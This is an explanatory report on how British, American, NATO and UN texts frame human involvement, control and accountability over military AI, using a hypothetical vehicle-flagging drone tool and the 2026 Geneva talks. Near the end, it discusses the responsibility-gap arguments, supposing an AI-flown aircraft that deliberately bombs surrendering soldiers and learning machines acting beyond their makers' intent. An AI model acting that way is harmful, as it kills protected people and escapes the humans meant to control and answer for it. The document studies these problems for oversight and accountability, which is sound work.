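# Human Involvement and Accountability in Military Human-Machine Teams

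## How people and AI systems share military tasks

A human-machine team consists of people and AI systems that share a task. Armed forces use such teams to schedule repairs, translate documents, search drone footage, plan operations and, in some cases, fire weapons. Most governments that field them also hold that a human must stay accountable for what the team does. Britain has explained in more detail than most how it plans to manage this. Its policy term is "context-appropriate human involvement", which means that the kind, timing and amount of involvement should fit the system, the task and the setting. Human involvement includes any act by a person that shapes what an AI system does or how people use its output, from choosing the data it learns from to investigating a mistake months after the event.

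### Dividing the work

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note on future forces, starts its case for teams by comparing what people and machines do well. Its rule of thumb is that the more clearly someone can state a task's rules and measures of success, the more likely a machine is to do it well. Sorting records, counting and classifying suit software, which does not tire. People cope better with ambiguity and with situations that nobody has met before. The note gives the example of a soldier assaulting a building in a city, who has to tell whether someone holding a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up.

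The case for military human-machine teams has also drawn on chess. In a 2005 tournament open to any mix of people and computers, two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had strong computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the amateurs' better way of working with their computers. The result is weak evidence about war, because the rules of chess never change and chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

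Part of the 2018 comparison is also out of date. The ministry listed images among the data that software handles less well, though it acknowledged that machines were already overtaking people at recognising them. Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues (2026), in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a guide for commanders from a NATO-linked air power centre, treat image recognition as a standard military use. But they agree with the 2018 warning about unfamiliar inputs, and expect systems to fail unpredictably in conditions outside their training data.

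Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which parts of a task go to people and which to machines. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence warned against automating whatever is easy and leaving the rest to people. It expected that approach to produce cheap systems with little resilience.

### Advice and action

A decision-support system gives people information, rankings or recommendations and leaves the action to them. In predictive maintenance, a typical logistics use, software estimates from sensor readings when an engine part will fail, and a maintenance officer decides whether to ground the aircraft. In intelligence work, image-recognition software marks objects in surveillance pictures, and an analyst decides what they are.

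Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. Air defence is the standard example. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) says that protecting a ship against hypersonic missiles may require a system that detects the threat and opens fire faster than a person could react. At that speed nobody can usefully approve each shot, but people can still exercise control in advance by deciding when to switch the system on, what area it covers and which kinds of incoming object it may fire at.

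The ministry wrote in the same policy that Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop them. By this term it meant weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. A ship's defences that fire on their own, within limits that people have set, can therefore be an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense and still comply with British policy.

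AI systems that only give advice are not always safer than those that act. The UK Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually cited as JSP 936, points out that errors can be harder to notice in systems that only produce information, because nothing physical goes wrong. A plausible but false output can lead a person to make a bad decision that is formally treated as entirely human.

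### Where the British phrase came from

The idea of teaming came from the 2018 concept note, which was mainly concerned with military advantage. Ministers were using the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" before a policy document supported it. On 1 November 2021 Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that British forces "do not use lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement", according to Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons*.

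In June 2022 the ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* made human-machine teaming the default approach to adopting AI, citing the 2018 note, and required context-appropriate human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. That involvement could be real-time supervision or setting the system's operating limits beforehand. JSP 936, published in November 2024, turned the policy into instructions for staff and applied them to AI across defence, including software for personnel departments. It also described context-appropriate human involvement as the means of achieving meaningful human control, the term more widely used internationally.

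The policy has since come under pressure. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* reports that the ministry began a review of its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026, and objects that the word "appropriate" can stretch to mean almost anything. In June, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) carried a report that British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. The official position has not changed, however. In December, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, the minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement. The objection to "appropriate" is fair as long as nobody specifies, for a particular system, which people must do what, and when.

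### A tool that looks for vehicles

In a hypothetical but ordinary system, a drone photographs a stretch of countryside, and software flags any images that may show a military vehicle. An analyst examines the flagged images, compares them with other intelligence and writes a report for a commander who has the authority to order a strike. The software is a decision-support system because it does not fire weapons.

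Six people shape how the tool is developed and used. The project owner decides what the tool is for and accepts it into service. The developer builds it and the tester checks it. The analyst works with its output every day, while the commander usually sees that output only through the analyst's report. A legal adviser advises the project owner during development and the commander during operations. In a real programme, each might be a team, and the developer would often work for a private company.

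Their work spans the tool's lifecycle: planning, design, testing, deployment, use, modification and withdrawal. During planning, the project owner asks whether AI suits the problem and writes down the operating conditions, meaning the settings, inputs and tasks the tool must handle. For this tool, they might be daylight pictures of open country in summer, taken with one type of camera.

During design, the developer trains a model on labelled pictures and chooses how confident it must be before it flags an image. That choice determines which images the analyst will see. Suppose the drone brings back 10,000 images, of which 100 show a military vehicle. At one setting, the tool flags 95 of those 100, and it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900. The analyst receives 293 flagged images, 198 of them flagged by mistake, and never sees the five vehicle images that the tool missed. A stricter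 setting would produce fewer false flags but miss more vehicles, so somebody has to decide which error is worse.

The tester then tries the tool on pictures that the developer did not use, including some at the edge of the operating conditions and some beyond it. At deployment, a unit receives the tool, trains its analysts and fits the tool's flags into its routine. During use, people need to monitor the tool's performance, which may drop if the enemy repaints its vehicles or the weather changes. If the developer retrains the model on winter pictures, that is a modification, and the earlier test results no longer apply to the tool in service. At withdrawal, the project owner retires the tool.

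In practice, the order is less clear. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes development, evaluation, deployment and revision as a continuous cycle. It reproduces a diagram, submitted to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, that marks "touchpoints" along a weapon's life where people, many of whom will never see the weapon in action, exert control or make later control possible.

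### From finding a target to reviewing the strike

Within the use stage, a decision to attack has its own steps. Armed forces divide them differently, but the sequence is roughly to find a possible target, identify it, assess it, approve the attack, strike, and review the result.

AI is most firmly established in the first stage, where it helps identify objects in sensor data. Drones, satellites and other sensors collect more than people can look through, so software sifts the material and suggests what an object might be. In the invented case, the tool does only this. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) states that American and Israeli forces have used AI to identify and select targets in the 2026 war with Iran. It also cites reports that an algorithm picked out a school that American forces then struck, that the data behind the choice may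 have been out of date, and that human checks missed the error.

Assessment means working out how valuable the target is, what an attack would do to the people and buildings around it, and which weapon to use, if any. Software increasingly gathers the data and proposes options. In January 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop decision software over four years for Asgard, an army targeting programme, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). The contracts cover the "Decide" part of what the ministry calls the Sense-Decide-Effect cycle. Critics quoted in the article expect that faster decisions will lead to more civilian deaths.

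When people ask for a human decision, most have the approval step in mind. Digital targeting can change who approves an attack as well as how quickly they do it. Software can bring a case to the commander sooner, and organisations can also save time by letting more junior officers approve attacks. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill, recommends that forces adapt their procedures and delegation of authority along with the technology, and keep legal safeguards as the pace rises. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the paper in August 2026.

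Chochtoulas and colleagues' general description of military AI as support for human judgement no longer fits every system used in strikes. Semafor reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator. According to War on the Rocks, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war.

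In the last step, people review the strike to establish what the weapon hit, whether the identification was right and what needs to change. Image recognition can help compare images from before and after the strike, but it cannot determine whether the analyst should have doubted the system's flag.

Britain now wants to connect these steps through the Digital Targeting Web, a network that would link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across land, air and sea. Sylvia argues in RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (November 2026) that the network's success will depend on organisation and trust as well as technology. A wrong flag could spread further and faster through such a network than a report passed from an analyst to one commander.

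### Three battlefield rules

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs every attack, whatever software helped to prepare it. Three of its rules matter most for targeting. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require planners and commanders, before and during an attack, to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if the facts turn out to be different.

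The vehicle tool helps with only a small part of this. It can recognise the shape of a tank, which is a military objective by its nature. A lorry may become a military objective through its use, but a lorry carrying ammunition can look just like one carrying vegetables. The tool does not count the people in the farmhouse next door or estimate what destroying the vehicle would gain. Its picture may be three hours old by the time the commander reads the report.

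Suppose the commander approves a strike on a flagged lorry that turns out to belong to a farmer. The developer set the threshold, the tester passed the tool, the project owner accepted it, the analyst confirmed the flag and the legal adviser raised no objection. Each of them was responsible in the sense of having a task to carry out. An accountable person must also explain and justify the outcome and face consequences for it. Who is accountable for the strike? Which legal and organisational duties did each of the six people have, from the first plan to the final order? How much human attention did the tool need, from whom and when, for anyone to be able to catch the mistake?

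## What human involvement, control and judgement require

All six people in the case of the farmer's lorry were involved in the strike. It is less clear whether any of them controlled it, or whether any of them used their own judgement about the lorry instead of passing on the software's output. Governments use "involvement", "control" and "judgement", often loosely, to describe the human role in military AI. In September 2026, diplomats in Geneva argued for days over the order in which two of these words should appear.

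### Involvement, control and judgement

Involvement is the broadest of the three terms. A contractor who labels training images is involved in every strike that the finished tool supports, but will probably never hear of any of them. Because involvement can be this slight, British policy needs to qualify the term with "context-appropriate".

Boardman and McNeish report the working description of control that a four-year NATO research group settled on. People control an AI system if they can make informed choices, in enough time, to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not want. An earlier description, which Boardman wrote with a colleague, mentioned only achieving the best operational outcome. Adding prevention brought the description closer to the law of armed conflict, which is largely about harm that people must avoid. Control in this sense is an ability, so a commander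 who lets a strike go ahead still has control if they could have called it off, but lacks it if they want to call it off and cannot reach the unit.

Judgement is a person's own assessment of the probable effects of using a system, and of whether using it would be lawful and worthwhile. The British delegation explained how judgement relates to control at the September talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate said that people first judge the expected effects of an attack, as the law requires, and then act on that judgement through "measures of control" over the weapon and over how and where people use it. Canada's delegate gave a similar account and added that people may take these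 measures before or during an attack.

Involvement, control and judgement can each exist without the others. A legal adviser may correctly judge that the evidence against a lorry is too weak to justify a strike, but have no power to stop it. An operator with an abort button who accepts every recommendation has control but exercises no judgement. An engineer would call a software boundary that turns a drone back at the edge of a valley a control, but nobody is exercising judgement when the drone turns back, because someone did that earlier when deciding where to draw the boundary.

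### Six dimensions of control

A NATO exploratory team divided control into six dimensions, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce. The vehicle-finding tool can illustrate all of them.

Freedom of choice is the degree to which a person can choose from all available courses of action. A commander whose screen shows three ranked targets can pick any of them, but may not think of waiting for better information if the screen does not offer that option. The ability to affect the system depends on which functions let users change its behaviour, either while it runs or by setting limits beforehand. The analyst can reject a flag but cannot recover the five vehicles that the tool missed, because the developer fixed the threshold that excluded them.

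People also need time to take in information, decide and act. If the analyst has two hours to review the 293 flagged images, they have less than 25 seconds for each. With an eight-hour shift, they would have about 98 seconds per image and could compare doubtful images with other intelligence.

One dimension is understanding the situation, such as who uses the road and whether anyone lives in the farmhouse. Another is understanding the system, which means knowing how good its information is, where that information came from and why the system made a particular recommendation. A commander may know the valley well but not know that the developer trained the model only on summer pictures. The remaining dimension is the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances, including how its surroundings will affect it. An analyst may understand why the tool flagged today's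 lorry but be unable to predict what it will do after the first snow.

The exploratory team stressed that each of these dimensions is a matter of degree. The degree changes during an operation as analysts tire, links fail or the enemy repaints its vehicles. Someone therefore has to decide how much of each dimension is enough for the task before anyone can say whether a human is in control. Boardman and McNeish list rapid reassessment of control during operations among the problems that still need work.

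A high level of one dimension does not make up for a lack of another. An analyst who has a whole day to study each image still has no control if the commander never reads the report. The dimensions can also conflict. For example, a fuller explanation of why the tool flagged a lorry improves the analyst's understanding but takes up more of the analyst's time. A project that aims for "more human control" without specifying which dimension can easily improve one while weakening another.

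### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the operator's position in relation to a loop, a term from control engineering for a system's repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must do something, such as approve a target, before the system can continue. A person on the loop watches the system run and can intervene, which engineers call supervisory control. When the person is out of the loop, the system completes its task and no one can intervene.

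Boardman and McNeish find the usual description of people as in or out of the loop clear but too simple, because it gives a person's position and omits what the person can do there. The analyst who clears a flagged image every 25 seconds is in the loop. A naval officer who restricts a weapon to ten minutes in an empty patch of sea, and then has no further contact with it, is out of the loop but may have much better control over what the weapon will hit.

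The picture also covers only one person at one moment, so it leaves out the developer, who set the vehicle tool's threshold months before the drone took off. Steven Umbrello, a philosopher whom Boardman and McNeish cite, argues that control over design is more stringent than control during use. He says it avoids assuming that an operator on the loop is enough, when that operator may not understand why the system behaves as it does. This is a good reason to look at design, but the operator is still needed, because designers cannot know who will be on a given road at a given time.

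The idea of a person "in the loop" is even less useful when systems are connected. Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system individually but lose control of the whole. For example, an operator could be in the loop of a strike drone but accept a target position that a second system had inferred from a third system's error.

### Control in advance

Sometimes nobody can supervise a system as it runs. An enemy may jam the link, or an incoming missile may leave too little time. One operator may have too many machines to watch, or more information than a person can absorb. Boardman and McNeish conclude that control in advance may be the only kind available in such cases. Researchers have proposed versions of it under names such as "advance control directives" and "work agreements". In each, people decide beforehand where, when and for how long the system may operate, what it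 may do, how it must respond to particular events and what will make it stop.

The people who set the system's limits have to foresee the legal and moral problems it might encounter, because nobody will be there to deal with them. Prediction then matters more than any other dimension, because the situation people need to understand has not happened yet.

Limits on time and area depend on each other. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can reach any point within about 17 kilometres in ten minutes. In an hour, it can reach any point within 100 kilometres, an area 36 times as large. A commander who allows the longer flight without setting a boundary would need to know who is present throughout the larger area.

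Forecasts also go out of date. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army uses for a time to carry soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. While the bus carries soldiers, the enemy may lawfully attack it. Afterwards the law protects it again, but an autonomous weapon that is already searching for it may not detect the change. A tank does not become a civilian object in this way, so the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Such a rule makes control in advance more reliable because people have less to predict.

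### Nominal control

Diplomats call it nominal control when a person is present but lacks the time, understanding or means to change the outcome. Boardman and McNeish describe the risk that an organisation will include somebody mainly to satisfy a policy. They also use researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and a person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a system that he or she could barely influence. Boardman and McNeish hold that such a person could not be responsible or accountable for what the system did.

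One way to recognise nominal control is to suppose that the system's output was wrong and ask whether the person could have discovered the error and acted in time to change what happened. A record of approving every recommendation does not prove that control was nominal, because a very good tool would justify a high approval rate. It is stronger evidence if the person had no source of information apart from the tool, or needed permission to refuse a recommendation from an officer who was never available.

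Control exercised in advance can also be nominal. A commander may sign a list of 4,000 pre-approved targets the night before an operation after reading only a few dozen. Another may draw a careful boundary on a map without knowing that the weapon's navigation drifts under jamming. An investigator who looked only at the moment of the strike would miss both problems.

### A ship, a targeting tool and a supply planner

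A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second. If a ship detects it 30 kilometres away, the crew has less than 18 seconds to respond, and the defensive system needs some of that time to aim and fire. Singapore's delegate cited air defence at the September talks when opposing a proposed clause under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. The delegate argued that nobody could intervene meaningfully in so short a time and that constant human control would contradict the idea of autonomy.

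The officer who switches on the ship's defences can still have a great deal of control beforehand, with perhaps hours to set their limits and check for airliners. An operator who watches the system and can switch it off will be too late to stop its first mistaken attack, but may prevent another. The ICRC (2026) observes that forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The same equipment in a crowded strait beneath a civilian air route would need tighter limits and a better picture of the traffic. If the crew could not get that picture, they might have to return to approving each engagement or leave the system off.

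A target-recommendation tool can look less safe than the ship's defences when assessed on the six dimensions, even though it looks safer on the loop picture because a person approves every target. The commander in the lorry case was working from a picture of the scene that was three hours old, heard about the tool's output only through a report and did not know about the vehicles it had missed. More approval steps would not have helped much, but the option of sending the drone back for another look, and enough time to do so, would have given the commander more choices and a better understanding of the situation, without any change to the software.

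Supply-planning software is further still from the weapon. It might forecast what each unit will need and book the lorries, fuel and spare parts. A logistics officer can usually reverse a bad order, and has days in which to do so. But if the software produces 5,000 orders a week, reading each for 30 seconds would take nearly 42 hours. The officer is more likely to set limits in advance and review exceptions. For example, the software might be allowed to reorder oil filters without approval, but not to move blood supplies or ammunition. The officer's judgement is mostly about whose need comes first, and seldom involves the rules on attacks. A mistake can still kill people, for example if the software forecasts falling demand after a quiet week and a field hospital runs out of blood.

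The United Nations talks deal with lethal autonomous weapons, so of the three systems they cover only the ship's defences. With the targeting tool, people carry out the attack, and the supply planner does not attack anything. British policy covers all three systems.

### British, American and NATO wordings

British policy uses all three words. In the passages that Boardman and McNeish quote, the Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". For AI in defence generally, it accepts that the level of control will vary with the system and its context, but says the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes is essential. Involvement is therefore the general term, covering both control and judgement.

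The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The judgement concerns the decision to use force, so a commander can meet the standard when launching a weapon, without being able to direct it afterwards.

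American diplomats have defended this distinction. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from the military academy at West Point, they said in 2025 and 2026 that existing law does not require standards such as "meaningful human control" and that such standards could restrict legitimate military capabilities. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Good faith is a standard for a person's conduct, and a person can meet it while having very little influence over the weapon. A commander who honestly and carefully relies on an incorrect flag acts in good faith but may still have only nominal control. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from June, uses another term, "authority", in its title.

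In their 2021 AI strategy, the NATO allies adopted principles for AI in general. They committed to developing and using it with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and with clear human responsibility. Under a separate principle, governability, people must be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. The allies thus accepted a specific element of human control, the ability to switch a system off, although they did not name the principle "human control".

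Of the three wordings, only the British one explicitly extends the human role across the whole lifecycle. All three rely on the word "appropriate" without quantifying it.

### How the United Nations text changed

For years the best-known phrase in this debate was "meaningful human control". Article 36 (2016), the British campaign group that popularised it, proposed four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability. The first three also appear in the NATO team's six dimensions. Critics found the phrase too ambiguous for law, and diplomats tried alternatives. By 2025 the draft they were considering used "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

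*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the talks from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists questions that the chair asked delegations about that version. He asked whether the phrase allowed indirect control, exercised before a system selects its target, and which features of the context should determine the amount and timing of control.

The chair was Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands. His group of government experts had a mandate to agree by consensus on the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States "should" ensure it through measures that include:

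- a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
- effects that the people responsible can anticipate and control, including through limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements;
- safeguards so that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during use;
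- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to military objects.

Most of these measures control the weapon in advance. Even the deactivation measure does not require a person to be able to act while the weapon is running, since a self-destruct mechanism would satisfy it.

During the final session in September 2026, the chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change, arguing that the old phrase encouraged people to read judgement and control as one concept and to infer continuing human control over a running weapon. Its delegate said people can also exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain supported the new order for a different reason. Portugal had said that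 control must be inherently human, and the British delegate replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require.

The delegates who preferred the old wording wanted to keep the link between "human" and "control". Greece could accept the new phrase because the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, wanted the phrase itself to include the link. In its statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty asked states to attach "human" to both "control" and "judgement". The concern is reasonable because, without the adjective, a government could count a software limit as the control and a commander's general decision to deploy the weapon as the judgement. That might be adequate for a ship in empty water but far too little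 for a drone over a town.

The ICRC's delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. An officer who cannot steer a missile can still control its effects by choosing the target and the timing. This interpretation answers Israel's objection to constant supervision, but it requires more than good faith, because people must actually be able to anticipate and limit what the weapon does.

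On 3 September the chair circulated a redraft, which he explained in another session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations thought that "shall" sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. The December draft had asked states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limits and expected effects. The chair explained that understanding is hard to guarantee, so the redraft asked only that these "can be understood". A weapon could meet the newer standard even if its operator understood very little about it, which is one way that control becomes nominal.

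The states adopted the report by consensus overnight on 4 and 5 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that Washington had sought flexibility on how human judgement is exercised, and quoted a campaigner who said that states had substantially diluted the text in the last hours. A few days later, In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to his summary, it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", specifies how people exercise them, and lists relevant measures.

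Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the affirmation of human control and judgement, but criticised states for removing references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Predictability and explainability bear directly on the six dimensions, because predictability lets a user foresee a system's behaviour and explainability helps a user understand its output. Human Rights Watch also holds that the final text covers only international humanitarian law. The chair's phrase is open to a broader reading, since Panama and Bangladesh had argued during the session that other branches of law, including human rights law, can also apply in armed conflict.

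The report also affects which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons. Before the states adopted it, in den Bosch put on record that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as one formation, and a general class of targets within which the machine chooses. Giving a weapon a class, such as "tanks", does not take it outside the description. The distinction is useful for control because a person who names only a class has decided what the machine may look for, but not which targets it will attack.

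### Governments read the agreement differently

On the last evening, Turkey said it joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing stage. In Turkey's view, the phrase "control and human judgement" adds nothing to existing law and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also maintained that a weapon may carry out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human has authorised earlier. It opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument.

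Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. It saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and claimed that these weapons could reduce harm. Austria, which wanted negotiations on a treaty protocol, said that humans must always remain in control. It regretted that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed, but it considered the agreed elements a solid basis for the next step.

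The ICRC had called the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiations and asked states to keep its detailed measures. It also wanted the draft to include the limit to objects that are military by nature and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It sought the ban because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk hitting civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. Human Rights Watch also supported a ban but was willing to leave it to later negotiations.

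These readings preceded the Review Conference of November 2026, where the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a binding protocol remains possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, and pointed to a call for negotiations that 163 states had supported in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed a mandate for such negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). But the 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Until at least 2028, then, the wording of September 2026 is likely to remain a non-binding reference point, and national policies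 will largely determine what human control is required in practice.

### Is "context-appropriate" too elastic?

The objection to "context-appropriate" is that it can excuse almost any arrangement. A force that wants to move fast can call a two-second approval appropriate, and outsiders cannot show that it is wrong if nobody set a standard beforehand. A government may also have to promise very little. Russia, for example, endorses human control but reserves the choice of method to itself. Austria warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law. Bangladesh's delegate had a similar concern about the measures in the draft, fearing that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would turn essential safeguards into options.

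Defenders of the phrase "context-appropriate" reply that any fixed rule would be wrong for some systems. If a person had to approve every shot, a ship could not use its missile defences in the emergencies they are meant for. Yet a targeting tool could satisfy the same rule even if its users had no time to think. Boardman and McNeish reach the same view about AI across defence, because purpose, threat, time pressure and risk differ too much for a single approach. "Meaningful" is also not obviously more definite than "context-appropriate", since it too leaves open how much control is enough.

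The defenders are right that no single amount of control will suit every system, but this does not settle who chooses the amount or whether anyone can check the choice. The ICRC and Canada disagree about whether every measure is required, which is a more practical question than which adjective to use. The ICRC's delegate told the September session that all the measures are necessary for every autonomous weapon, although their details will vary. For instance, users must be able to limit the area in which a weapon operates, but no rule prescribes its size in square kilometres. Canada's delegate did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, which would allow a force to leave some out. The ICRC's approach keeps the flexibility that the ship needs and gives critics something to inspect. To do the same, Canada's would have to require at least a written reason for each omission.

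British policy could meet the objection in a similar way, system by system. The NATO research group drafted sample requirements that call for "sufficient time" and "sufficient functionality", and left each project to replace those words with something measurable. For the vehicle tool, the project owner might specify that an analyst has at least two minutes for each flagged image, that no commander approves a strike on a picture more than 30 minutes old, and that any attack on a lorry needs a second source of intelligence. People can dispute specific requirements like these and tell when a unit has broken them, which they cannot do with an undefined phrase. But at two minutes each, the 293 flagged images would take almost ten hours to review, so the unit would need a second analyst or a stricter setting that misses more vehicles.

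## What makes a person accountable for a team's decision

Requirements such as two minutes per image and a second source for every lorry set out what people in a unit must be able to do. If the unit meets them all and still hits a farmer's lorry, someone has to answer for the strike, but the requirements do not identify who. The word "responsible" is not much help either, because people use it for several connections between a person and a harm.

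### Cause, task, account, liability and blame

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, separates three of these connections with the example of a scientist who handles poison in a glass tube. If a fly gets into her eye and she stumbles and breaks the tube, she causes her colleagues' deaths but has done nothing wrong. If she drops the tube to kill them, she is also to blame. Whatever happens to the tube, her job gives her duties, such as making sure the room is properly sealed.

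Military teams also need the ideas of accountability and liability. In the lorry case, each of the five terms could fit someone different.

| Term | Meaning | Whom it could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Something the person did contributed to it | The developer, who set the threshold at which the tool flagged the lorry |
| Responsible | The person had a task or duty to carry out | The analyst, whose job was to check the flag |
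| Accountable | The person must explain and justify the outcome, and may face consequences | The commander, who approved the strike |
| Liable | The person or organisation may face a legal penalty or have to make good the harm | The state, which might have to compensate the farmer's family |
| Morally blameworthy | The person acted badly, given what he or she knew or should have known | The tester, if he or she hid poor results on farm lorries |

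All five can also apply to one person, such as a commander who orders a strike on a lorry while knowing it belongs to a farmer. But a person can be accountable without being to blame. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) describes a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the rescue is risky. The climber and one ranger die. The commander must explain the decision and perhaps apologise for the harm, but may have decided well.

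Philosophers usually call a person "morally responsible" if others may fairly praise them, blame them or call on them to explain. The term covers both "accountable" and "blameworthy", and some of the disagreement among philosophers about AI comes from treating the two as the same.

### The responsibility-gap argument

According to one well-known argument, AI systems can do harm for which nobody can fairly answer. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to autonomous weapons. Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

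1. When someone suffers a wrongful harm, somebody should answer for it.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they could control and foresee.
3. Nobody can both control and foresee a particular act of a learning system.
4. So when such an act does wrongful harm, nobody can fairly answer for it.

Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone answers for the killing. In his view, an army that kills without anyone taking responsibility treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. The requirement is also practical, because nobody can prosecute a war crime without identifying a culprit. Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to hold responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result.

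The link between accountability and control comes from Matthias. He explains that an ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, because everybody knows how candles behave. People who burn their house down with one are therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

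No manual can fully describe how a learning machine will behave. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that remembers which kinds of ground were easy to cross, and eventually steers itself into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no such command, and the programmer could not have known what the vehicle would learn on Mars. Inspecting a neural network would not have helped, because it contains no list of what it has learned. Matthias adds that if a system learns by trial and error while in use, errors are part of how it works and not simply a defect.

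Sparrow considers who might answer for an AI-flown aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Blaming its programmers may be unfair if they warned that it could attack the wrong people, or if it learned to act in ways they did not intend. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too immature to answer for what they do. He concludes that using these weapons would be unfair either to the victims, if nobody answers for the attack, or to an officer held responsible for something beyond his or her control.

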